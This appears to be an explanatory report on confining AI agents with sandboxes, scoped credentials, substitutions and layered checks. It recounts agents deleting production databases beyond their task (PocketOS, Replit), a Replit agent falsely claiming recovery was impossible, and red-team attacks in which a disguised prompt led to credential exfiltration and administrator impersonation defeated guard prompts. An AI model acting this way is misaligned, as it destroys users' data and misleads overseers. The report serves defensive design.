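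A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own operating system. Ordinary sandboxes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A separate layer of software called a hypervisor enforces the virtual machine's boundary from outside. The agent can reach only the folders that someone has connected to the machine, but it can still damage those folders and use whatever network access the machine has. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a design that also protects the project. The agent gets a read-only view of the code and works on a copy, with no way to write back to the original.

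An outbound network filter controls which outside addresses a program can contact. In Claude Code on Linux, a sandboxed command has no network connection of its own and can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of each requested host against a list of allowed hosts. If the name is not on the list, the proxy refuses the connection or the harness prompts for a decision, depending on the settings. When the proxy blocks a connection, the agent sees the name of the host. The proxy does not normally decrypt the traffic, so it cannot distinguish a download from an upload to the same host. *Steerability via constraints* accepts the same limitation in its filter to keep the proxy from accessing the content of the traffic.

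If an agent's database role lacks delete rights, the database returns a permission error when the agent tries to delete something, as it did for the support agent. The agent can still do everything else the role allows. A role usually can't restrict actions by amount or circumstance, but a gateway between the agent and the service can. *Agent Safety is a Box*, by the AWS engineer Brooker, gives the example of a refund tool whose gateway accepts only refunds below 500. Brooker argues that no prompt can bypass this rule, because the network stops the agent from reaching the service any other way. The sample rule would still permit many refunds of 499. Brooker's fuller version also allows only one refund per order.

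Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents the agent from copying it. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real key. The command puts the placeholder in its request, and a proxy replaces it with the real key only if the request is going to a host the user allows. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send the key to any other host, that host receives only the placeholder. The agent can still use the key at permitted hosts for anything the key authorizes, such as deleting a database.

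A short-lived token limits how long a credential works. The service that receives the token checks whether it has expired and, if it has, returns an authentication error. Until the token expires, the agent can do anything it permits, which may be a lot even in a short time, since a deletion takes seconds. The larger benefit is probably that forgotten copies, such as a token someone left in a file, soon stop working.

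Revocation cancels a token before it expires. The service then rejects any further requests made with that token, but revocation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Someone has to notice the problem first, unless software revokes the token automatically. Rashidi describes one design, PORTICO, that withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it is complete.

### Whether the agent can alter the control

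NIOSH wrote its five criteria for a good engineering control with workplace equipment in mind. The ratings below apply those criteria to agents and are inferences from how sandboxes, permissions and credentials work.

| Limit | Part of the original design | Blocks the hazard at its source | Agent cannot alter it | Needs little action | Does not hinder the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Built into Claude Code, but off by default | Partly | Yes, with its settings protected and no way to run commands outside | After setup | Some tools fail |
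| Virtual machine | In some products | Partly | Yes, barring a flaw in the hypervisor | After setup | Start-up can fail |
| Network filter | Often part of a sandbox | No, it does not prevent local damage | Yes, if it runs outside the sandbox | The list needs upkeep | New hosts need permission |
| Database role | Yes, in most databases | Yes | Yes, unless the agent finds a stronger account | After setup | Blocks only what the role forbids |
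| Credential kept outside | Optional in Claude Code | No, the agent can still use it | Yes | Setup for each credential | Some requests fail |
| Short-lived token | Depends on the service | No, it limits duration | Yes, if the agent cannot renew it | If renewal is automatic | Long tasks need renewal |
| Revocation | Depends on the service | No, it acts afterwards | Yes, if the agent cannot get a new token | Only if automatic | Yes, until someone uses it |

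The agent's ability to alter the control matters more here than for most machine guards. A coding agent edits files, and sandbox settings are often stored in files. If the agent can change those settings, on its own initiative or because of a planted instruction, the sandbox restricts it only as long as it leaves them alone.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks the commands inside it from writing to Claude Code's own settings files, even in the project folder. It also protects shell startup files and folders that hold hooks. A user can't exempt one of these files without turning off file isolation altogether. NVIDIA recommends that agents never be allowed to change such files, even with approval, and that people edit them by hand. It considers this mandatory, along with network controls and a block on writing outside the workspace.

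By default, if a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may request to run it outside. Depending on the mode, the harness sends the request to the user or the automated checker, or runs the command without a check. An existing permission rule that covers the command can also approve it. An approval request, with its weaknesses, then replaces the sandbox as the barrier for that command. An administrator can turn this option off.

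Limits enforced on another machine are easier to protect. A database stores its roles internally, so an agent with an ordinary account cannot gain more rights by editing a file. The database role is therefore the strongest control in the table, although it protects only the database.

### Three products and three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic explained how it confines agents in three products that run in different places and have different users.

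The chat service, claude.ai, runs the agent's code on Anthropic's servers in a container, a group of programs isolated from the rest of the machine. A layer called gVisor separates those programs from the server's kernel. The container's files last only for the session. The agent can therefore damage little on the user's side, but it also can't work on the user's own files.

Claude Code runs on the user's machine, and its approval requests assume a developer who can judge a shell command.

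Claude Cowork does office work on the user's computer. Most of its users could not be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine with access to a folder that the user selects. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The last option turns the rule "never delete these files" into a technical barrier, although the agent could presumably still overwrite their contents. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and each session gets a narrower token that Anthropic can revoke without cancelling the user's own.

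The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so no program outside could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop out and left only code execution inside. It says this reduced security only slightly because the virtual machine still confines the code. Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers outside, where they run like any other program on the computer, so administrators now have to decide which of them to trust.

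Anthropic's best argument for barriers comes from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions from a colleague. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt.

This result comes from one carefully written prompt, so it doesn't show how often disguised requests succeed in general. It does show that training and automated checks, which look for actions the user did not want, can miss a disguised request when the user supplies the instruction, as happened here. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would work reliably: a network filter that blocks the transmission whatever the intent, and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach. Claude Code's sandbox supplies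 only the first by default, because it lets commands read credential files unless the user restricts them.

### Failures of the barriers

Anthropic also describes cases in which its barriers failed. In one, Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder led the agent to upload other files through that service to an attacker's account. The filter let the data through because the service was on its list of allowed destinations.

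Anthropic now treats approving a destination as permission to use every function available there. A large service may let anyone open an account and receive files, so a list of permitted hosts is a much less reassuring measure of safety. Anthropic's fix was a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

Other failures arose because Claude Code read a project's settings before it asked the developer whether to trust the folder. Those settings could contain commands, so a malicious project could run code before the developer agreed to trust it. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision before reading the settings. Rashidi checked the US government's vulnerability database and confirmed two patched flaws in Claude Code's trust step, one of which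 could leak access keys.

In Anthropic's experience, the established components, including the hypervisor and gVisor, worked, while the custom proxy failed. Anthropic attributes this to the years of attacks the established tools have survived. A company that writes its own filter should probably expect it to be the weak point.

Other vendors' products have flaws too. Rashidi reports that contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and the coding tool Cursor. The rules excluded entries that persuaded a model to misbehave without crossing a security boundary.

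### Attacks by NVIDIA's red team

Specialists at NVIDIA spent six months attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four problems that kept recurring:

- The agent answered people who should not have been able to use it.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing connections.
- It could read credentials in plain text.

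The most common protection the team encountered was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model acting as a judge. The team regularly got past both, often just by claiming to be an administrator debugging the system.

Barriers made the attacks harder but did not always stop them. Where a network filter was in place, the team had to work entirely through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. The team could still get credentials by coaxing the agent into repeating them in the chat, which the filter didn't cover. Keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them would have protected them better.

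NVIDIA gives no success rates, and its specialists were more persistent than most people who will talk to an agent. Persistence makes attacks more likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. A model's own resistance may be adequate for a tool that strangers can't reach, but much less so if they can try as often as they like.

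Rashidi's review includes one direct measurement of an enforced limit, the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a policy before it runs. With a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to zero. This result assumes that nobody has compromised the system that enforces the policy, and the failures at Anthropic show that this cannot be taken for granted.

### Interlocks at a scientific facility

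The comparison with machine guarding is closest in laboratories, where agents control physical equipment. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on agents that help run instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. They recommend treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller".

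The instrument's firmware or control software should enforce the limits on motor range, motor speed and exposure, as well as the interlocks on shutters and detectors. If the agent requests a movement outside the permitted range, the request should fail before it reaches the hardware. A human operator can override the agent at any time.

Du and colleagues also propose a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. It would let the agent read a named set of values and change only those its task requires. Because the gateway runs separately, changing the agent's code cannot lift the restriction, and a script that opens its own connection still has to go through the gateway. This meets the NIOSH criterion on tampering about as well as any design discussed here.

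Du and colleagues note that permissions alone don't stop two authorized programs from moving the same motor at once, which can cause trouble. Their paper calls for a shared lock that only one program can hold at a time, placed where agents, scripts and human operators all have to use it. A lock inside the agent's harness would coordinate only the agent's own calls.

These recommendations come from experience at the facility, and no accident statistics support them. They are easier to adopt there than in an office because laboratory instruments often had interlocks before anyone connected an agent to them, while a company's email account or file store may have no comparable safeguard.

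### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day.

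The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

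The agent had two sets of written rules, Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. When asked afterwards to explain itself, it quoted an instruction never to guess and a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. The second rule did not strictly cover what happened, because git is a program for tracking versions of code and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent's reply, which Crane treats as a confession, is better evidence of which rules the agent had than of why it broke them, because the model composed the explanation after the event.

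Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation or environment and were all effectively unlimited. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, stating that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project and environment. PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

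Abdelwahab and Crane may both be partly right. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted one that could change domains and do nothing else. A token tied to the staging environment should still have failed against a production volume.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the same volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and that the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. A later reply, apparently from staff, in the Railway forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the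 production data?* mentions separating backups from volumes so that deleting a volume doesn't delete its backups. This suggests Crane's complaint about the ordinary backups had some basis.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, quotes Crane's update on the Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out, which Cooper confirmed. Crane's original post about the loss had more than 6.8 million views by the time of the report, so many readers have probably heard about the loss but not the recovery.

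Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion easy to undo. When a person deleted a volume through its website, the system waited 48 hours before erasing anything. The older API the agent used erased the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. The original arrangement resembled a press with a guard on the operator's side but none at the back. It was tolerable while few people used the older API.

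Several of the limits described earlier would not have helped. A placeholder would have hidden the token, but the agent could still have used it. A network filter would have stopped the request only if Railway's address was missing from the list of allowed addresses, and a company that hosts its service on Railway might well have included it. Expiry could have worked, since the token was still on disk after it had served its original purpose. The surest fix was a token with narrower permissions, but someone had to choose it. Rashidi observes that the enforcement systems in the review all assume an honest policy author and do not address mistakes in the policy. The PocketOS incident involved such a mistake, made by people who did not realise they were setting a policy.

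### What the barriers cost

A sandbox takes work to set up, and a failed setup can go unnoticed. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two additional packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may require another change before it can start. It does not run directly on Windows. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, according to Anthropic. A company that depends on the sandbox should change this default so that the program exits instead, and then have the agent attempt something forbidden to confirm that the sandbox blocks it.

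Buyers may also struggle to tell how far to trust a sandbox. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account partly because sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation.

Isolating an agent can prevent a company's other defences from monitoring it. Many companies install software on staff computers to detect intrusions, but that software registers Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring. A security team may therefore have to choose between confining the agent more tightly and being able to monitor it live.

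The slowdown from isolation seems tolerable. Rashidi reports that one system for isolating an agent's components added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its developers tested. NVIDIA says the overhead of virtual machines is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

Blocked tasks are likely to cause more trouble, because they give people a reason to weaken the sandbox. Claude Code lets users list commands that run outside the sandbox, and if an entry covers every command of a powerful tool, the agent can do anything that tool can do. Anthropic recommends granting access to one more folder or host instead, where that is enough, so that the command stays in the sandbox.

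The agent that clears old test records would probably run into this problem right away, because most database programs ignore the proxy settings that Claude Code's sandbox relies on and so can't connect even to a permitted host. A developer in a hurry might let the database program run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access to files and the network. The permissions on the agent's database account would then be the only enforced limit on what a mistaken command could do to the production records.

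## Removing or replacing dangerous capabilities

The agent that clears old test records needs to delete rows in a test database, but it does not need a login to the production database. Elimination means removing that login from the machine, so no sandbox is needed to block its use. Substitution gives the agent a less dangerous way to do the same job, such as working on a copy of the records. Administrators who choose only between a prompt and a sandbox miss both options because they assume that the agent will keep the capability.

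### Whether the task needs the capability

Before adding safeguards to an AI system, an employer can ask whether the task needs AI. In Sadowski's example, a laser curtain or a door switch might replace the camera system that shuts off dangerous machinery. The camera software could miss some workers if its developers trained it on an unrepresentative sample of people. The curtain and the switch avoid this problem because they do not have to recognise anyone. Replacing the camera eliminates only the recognition errors. The machinery is as dangerous as before, and the curtain is itself an engineering control. Sadowski thinks some employers may choose the algorithm for its "cool factor" even when it makes work no safer or more productive.

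OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares ways of processing an invoice. Conventional software pays invoices that match its rules and stops at anything else. An agent can interpret an unusual invoice, but if it finds that a subscription is about to lapse, it may try to renew the subscription, committing the company to a contract that wasn't part of the agent's task. A company whose invoices nearly all fit fixed rules could leave payment to conventional software and use an agent only to prepare questions about the rest.

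Some developers have moved back towards fixed workflows. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. One had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own search queries. The agent was more adaptable but its results were less repeatable, and by the time of the interview it ran as a "predefined workflow".

A developer can also remove a single operation and keep the rest of a tool. Prisma, which makes database software, used to offer to reset a database when its structure no longer matched the project's recorded changes, and typing "y" erased all the data. Version 6.5 removed this offer. The reset command still exists, but since version 6.15 the software blocks the most destructive commands from an agent until a person consents. Blocking is weaker than removal because it depends on the software detecting the agent and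 the person paying attention. Prisma considers these changes insufficient and wants a system in which nobody can start the catastrophic action.

### Safer versions of the same function

The table lists four substitutions for agents. The remaining dangers are partly inferences.

| Dangerous function | Substitute | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Querying live records | A read-only copy | The agent can still disclose what it reads. |
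| Deleting records | Append-only records, in which a later entry can reverse a deletion | Someone has to notice the mistake. |
| Trying out changes on a real database | A temporary database with test data | The agent may use the real one if it can reach it. |
| Sending a message or changing a project's code | A draft | The reviewer may miss the problem. |

OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that can propose a code change but cannot merge it into the project. If text planted in the project instructs the agent to disable a security test, the agent may propose that change, but the change does not reach production by itself. Limiting an agent to drafts gives less protection against leaks. OpenAI points out that even if an outgoing message requires approval, the agent has already read the sensitive records and may still disclose them by another permitted route.

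Destructive commands do no harm in a temporary database. Prisma recommends a written rule that the agent create one whenever a task needs a database, instead of using whichever one is in the project's settings. The protection depends on the agent following that rule, so by the sorting test the rule is an administrative control, even though it calls for a substitution.

A substitute can also bring new dangers. OSHA's *Transitioning to Safer Chemicals* calls such cases "regrettable substitutions", and NIOSH advises employers to compare the new risks with the original ones. Wayne expects that switching to append-only records could require a lot of retraining and new software, which would create more room for mistakes and bugs. Such a database might also keep personal data that a customer has asked the company to erase. Delayed deletion is easier to adopt because existing commands keep working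 and the data is eventually erased. Railway, for example, extended its 48-hour wait to its API after the PocketOS loss, but the wait helps only if someone notices the mistake in that time.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent deleted a live database, the only one it had to work on. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, was using the agent to build an app on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. After nine days of work, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

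Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing without approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and reports that the agent kept changing code anyway. The agent then ran commands that deleted the database. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry dates the deletion to 18 July. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, replied that it had run unauthorized commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty. The model generated this explanation after the event, as at PocketOS, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

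The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin recovered the data, but he could easily have believed the agent and given up. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

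The underlying problem was that the development version and the live app shared one database, which Lemkin had not expected. Only the written instruction protected the live data, and SaaStr says Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a true freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Within days the company announced separate databases for development and production, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as a beta release. Masad also promised a mode for planning with the agent without risk to the code, but SaaStr doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

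According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but can read the production database only through a read-only copy. The development database and the copy are both substitutes for direct access to the live records, so protecting those records from the agent no longer depends on repeated warnings. A user who wants the agent to leave the code alone may still have to rely on instructions.

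### Whether a substitution can fail

Wayne's rule of thumb is that substitutions, unlike engineering controls, cannot fail. By that rule, a delete command sent to a read-only copy should never reach the original. Wayne doubts the rule and cites the exception of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors but lets programmers bypass some of its guarantees.

Replit's older database system is a clearer counterexample. A user could fork an app, or copy it to work on separately. But the fork also copied the connection details for the original's database, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Someone who experimented on the fork to keep the original safe could have damaged the original's records. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

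Changes to a substitute can also reach the original later. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production database. If the agent has renamed a column of telephone numbers in development and the user does not confirm the rename when publishing, the live telephone numbers are lost. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of the production database, and waits for approval, so this protection again depends on a person reading a request carefully.

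At PocketOS, the agent was working in staging, a substitute for production, when it found a token that also worked on production. The Texas hospital had a similar problem when it bought safety syringes but left the old devices within reach. Wayne's rule therefore holds only if the agent cannot reach the original. Keeping the original out of reach usually takes permissions and well-guarded credentials, which are engineering controls and can fail.

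### Combinations of capabilities

Some capabilities are much more dangerous together than apart. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three. In one of Willison's examples, the attacker emails a user's assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset emails and delete them from the inbox.

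Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft. An agent that reads no untrusted text never receives the request, an agent without private data has nothing to steal, and an agent that cannot communicate externally cannot deliver what it finds. Willison does not refer to the hierarchy of controls, but his advice amounts to elimination applied to a combination of capabilities.

Willison prefers removing capabilities to relying on instructions or filters because models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source. Some vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites a test of 12 defences in which human attackers got past every one. Newer models resist attacks better, but persistent attackers still sometimes get through, which may be too often for an assistant that reads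 email from strangers.

A single tool can supply all three capabilities, so counting tools is not enough to detect the combination. Willison describes one for GitHub, the code-hosting service, that could read public reports from anyone, access private projects and publish proposed code changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

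- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties in a single session, without a fresh context window, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check.

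Meta works through an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. The losses in the last column are inferences.

| Property restricted | How Email-Bot changes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It processes only email from trusted senders, such as close friends. | Help with mail from anyone else |
| Private data | It runs without sensitive data, for example in a test environment. | Help with the real inbox |
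| External communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. | Automatic replies to new contacts |

Only the second row removes a property completely, and it leaves an email assistant with no real email. The first row depends on the list of trusted senders, and an attacker might take over a friend's account. The third row can depend on a person paying attention, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm blindly.

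An agent can also swap one capability for another during a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access but no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally when it gains access to internal systems. A planted instruction may still be in the context window, but the agent can no longer send private data out.

The rule would not have prevented the deletions at Replit or PocketOS. Neither account involves an attacker, and the agents needed only access to a sensitive system and the power to change it, a combination the rule allows. Meta says that following the rule is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

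### What developers give up

People often want an assistant that reads their data, follows outside events and acts on both, which takes all three capabilities in the trifecta. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, reports that pilot projects fail when companies constrain agents so tightly that they become ineffective. A strict list of permitted destinations can break up the trifecta, but the agent then cannot browse freely or try a new service, and someone has to maintain the list.

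Twelve of the 35 developers at IBM described the same tension between safeguards and the agent's performance. One told Lee and colleagues that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product becomes. Twenty-two mentioned added engineering costs.

Fifteen developers restricted how freely the agent could adapt, for example with predetermined actions or a fixed response format. Eight limited its tools and environment, and five gave it easier or narrower goals. One developer barred the agent from using a confidential sales database together with Google Search, a small-scale version of Willison's advice. Such a ban needs enforcement outside the model. Developers often put access rules in prompts, and one complained to Lee and colleagues that these "are not really constraints".

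Some developers instead made actions reversible, so that "whatever the agent does can be undone". This seems to reduce the agent's usefulness less, because it keeps the function. But two developers, including the one quoted, noted that not every action can be reversed. For example, disclosing a customer's record to an outsider can't be undone once the outsider has read it.

Lee and colleagues interviewed people at a single company, all of whom had already worked on such risks. The developers expected their products to lose some usefulness, but the study did not measure how much. A company could estimate the loss by running the same tasks with and without a capability and comparing how many the agent completes. If the agent rarely needs the capability, removing it will have little effect on that number.

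### When the hazard moves elsewhere

When an agent loses a capability, the work remains. If the old records still have to be deleted, a tired engineer may end up doing it by hand with full rights to both databases. Wayne's accident, for example, involved two terminal windows and no AI. Sadowski suggests eliminating an algorithm where it is unnecessary or performs no better than fixed software or people, so an employer should first consider who or what will do the job instead.

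Asking a person to consent also moves part of the hazard to the approval step. Prisma's refusal of destructive commands and Meta's fallback for agents with all three properties both leave the decision to someone who may approve requests out of habit.

The hazard can also move to a tool the company does not control. OpenAI warns that users can turn to less governed alternatives when controls make legitimate work difficult. An employee whose approved agent cannot open customer records might paste them into a personal chatbot account. In a similar workplace example from Wayne, a ban on entering a warehouse forces staff to take a detour past a different hazard.

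The company could run a script that builds a new test database each night and discards the previous one, so that neither the agent nor an engineer would need to delete old test records individually. The script could still discard the wrong database, but an engineer could review the script before its first run and give it an account that works only on the test server.

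## How safeguards combine and how much risk remains

A company might give an agent a written rule, send its commands to an automated checker and restrict its database account. The hierarchy ranks these safeguards but doesn't show how much risk remains when a company uses all of them. Chemical engineers work that out with a method called layer of protection analysis.

### Layer of protection analysis

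The method starts with how often something dangerous happens, such as an operator pumping too much petrol into a storage tank. It multiplies that rate by each safeguard's chance of failing when needed:

rate of harm = rate of dangerous events × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

Engineers add up the results for every way the accident could start and compare the total with a target. If the total is too high, they use the gap to work out how reliable another layer would have to be.

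*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, sets three conditions for counting a safeguard as a layer:

- It is effective, which means that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time without help from another layer.
- It is independent of the other layers and of whatever started the event.
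- It is auditable, so people can test it and confirm that it still works.

A high-level alarm meets the first condition only if someone responds to it and can stop the flow. Procedures don't meet it, because they cannot identify a hazard or act on one. A written rule for an agent is not a layer for the same reason. It belongs in the first term of the formula, because it changes how often the agent attempts something dangerous.

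HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says a person who has to respond to an alarm typically fails 10% of the time, and 1% at best. Automatic shutdowns can be more reliable. The fuel storage guidance gives an example, using invented data, of a shutdown that fails about 0.4% of the time. It adds the failure rates of the sensor, control unit and valve, because the shutdown fails if any one of them does. The rates for separate layers are multiplied, because an accident happens only if every layer fails.

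Suppose an operator does a filling task once a week and makes a dangerous mistake 1% of the time, or 0.52 times a year. If the alarm response fails 10% of the time and the shutdown fails 0.4% of the time, the tank would overflow about once in 4,800 years. But if the person who made the mistake also answers the alarm, the alarm doesn't count as a safeguard in the simplest form of the method, and the estimate becomes once in 480 years.

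### A rough estimate for an agent

The same multiplication works for an agent and its checker. In the OverEager-Bench experiment, one model took an out-of-scope action in 17.1% of tasks when nobody stated the limits. Anthropic reports that its automated checker misses about 17% of overeager actions. Multiplying the two rates, an out-of-scope action would get through in about 2.9% of tasks.

These figures come from different tests, with different agents and different actions, and the multiplication assumes that the checker does equally well on whatever this agent produces. It also treats each such task as containing a single out-of-scope action. The result is very sensitive to the checker's miss rate:

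| Assumed miss rate | Basis | Tasks in 200 with an action that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Low end of the plausible range in Anthropic's test | 3 |
| 17% | Anthropic's estimate | 6 |
| 30% | High end of that range | 10 |
| 81% | Ji and colleagues' test on ambiguous requests | 28 |

The estimate is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting losses. Many of the actions that get through would also do little harm.

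### Repeated attempts and lasting faults

If each task has a 2.9% chance of letting an out-of-scope action through, an agent has about a 0.3% chance of completing 200 tasks without one. Repetition also helps attackers. If a prompt injection works 0.1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Anthropic reports a success rate of 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

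The two figures need not match. Anthropic gives the single-attempt rate as "roughly 0.1%", and a true rate of 0.06% would produce 5.8% after 100 independent attempts. Targets may also differ in how easily they can be broken. Suppose 7% of them can be broken, with a 1.4% chance on each attempt, and the rest cannot. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but only about 5.3% of all targets are broken within 100 attempts, because repeated attacks on the others never succeed. Adaptation should raise the rate over 100 attempts, since an attacker learns from each refusal. We cannot tell from the reported numbers how much each of these effects matters.

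A database permission fails in a different way. An account without the right to delete records cannot delete them even if it sends the same command 100 times. But if an administrator restores that right by mistake, every attempt succeeds, starting with the first, until someone notices.

The main question for a permission is therefore how long a fault lasts. According to the formula in the fuel storage guidance, a fault that can appear at any time and that only a test can reveal lasts on average half the interval between tests, plus repair time. Suppose someone mistakenly restores an agent's delete rights once every five years on average. The protection is then missing about 10% of the time with a yearly test (0.2 faults a year × half a year) and about 0.8% of the time with a monthly test.

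### Shared causes of failure

Multiplying failure rates is safe only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. SEPA's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance from Scotland's environmental regulator, gives the example of two tank alarms that rely on one level sensor. If the sensor fails, neither alarm works, so they count as one layer. The backups that Crane described at PocketOS had the same weakness, because deleting the storage volume deleted them too. Such backups can still help restore a corrupted record, but they don't protect against losing the volume.

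The combined miss rate of any two layers equals the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the second layer also misses. This share can be far higher than the second layer's overall miss rate.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table shows how often pairs of safeguards missed the same dangerous action.

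| Pair | Each one's own miss rate | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge missed about half of what the first had missed, while the text patterns missed only about 12% of it. By Yang's measure, the two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, since one judge's miss rate of 0.105 raised to the power 1.3 is about 0.05, the rate at which both missed. Judges from different vendors did little better than judges from the same one.

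Encouragingly, Yang found no sign that the text patterns' errors were linked to the judges' errors, but the data were too sparse to establish independence. The patterns missed 53% of dangerous actions in one collection of cases, which mostly involved cloud systems they did not cover. The study also included no attempts to evade the safeguards, and text patterns are easy to evade.

Other research also finds that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is greater among more accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that correlation, ten judges are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

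Changing the type of checker may not make errors less correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared models' written verdicts with probes, which read a model's internal activity. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts (0.28 against 0.25). Pairs of probes still wrongly accepted the same claim less often than pairs of written verdicts did, because each probe was more accurate.

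Layers can also lack the same information. The fuel storage guidance describes a colleague who checks that a valve is closed, but relies on the first operator to say which valve. If the operator chose the wrong one, the colleague will confirm that the wrong valve is closed. Automated checkers had much the same problem when they had no information about whose files the agent could delete. If an agent and its checker both depend on one sentence that states the limits, leaving it out weakens both.

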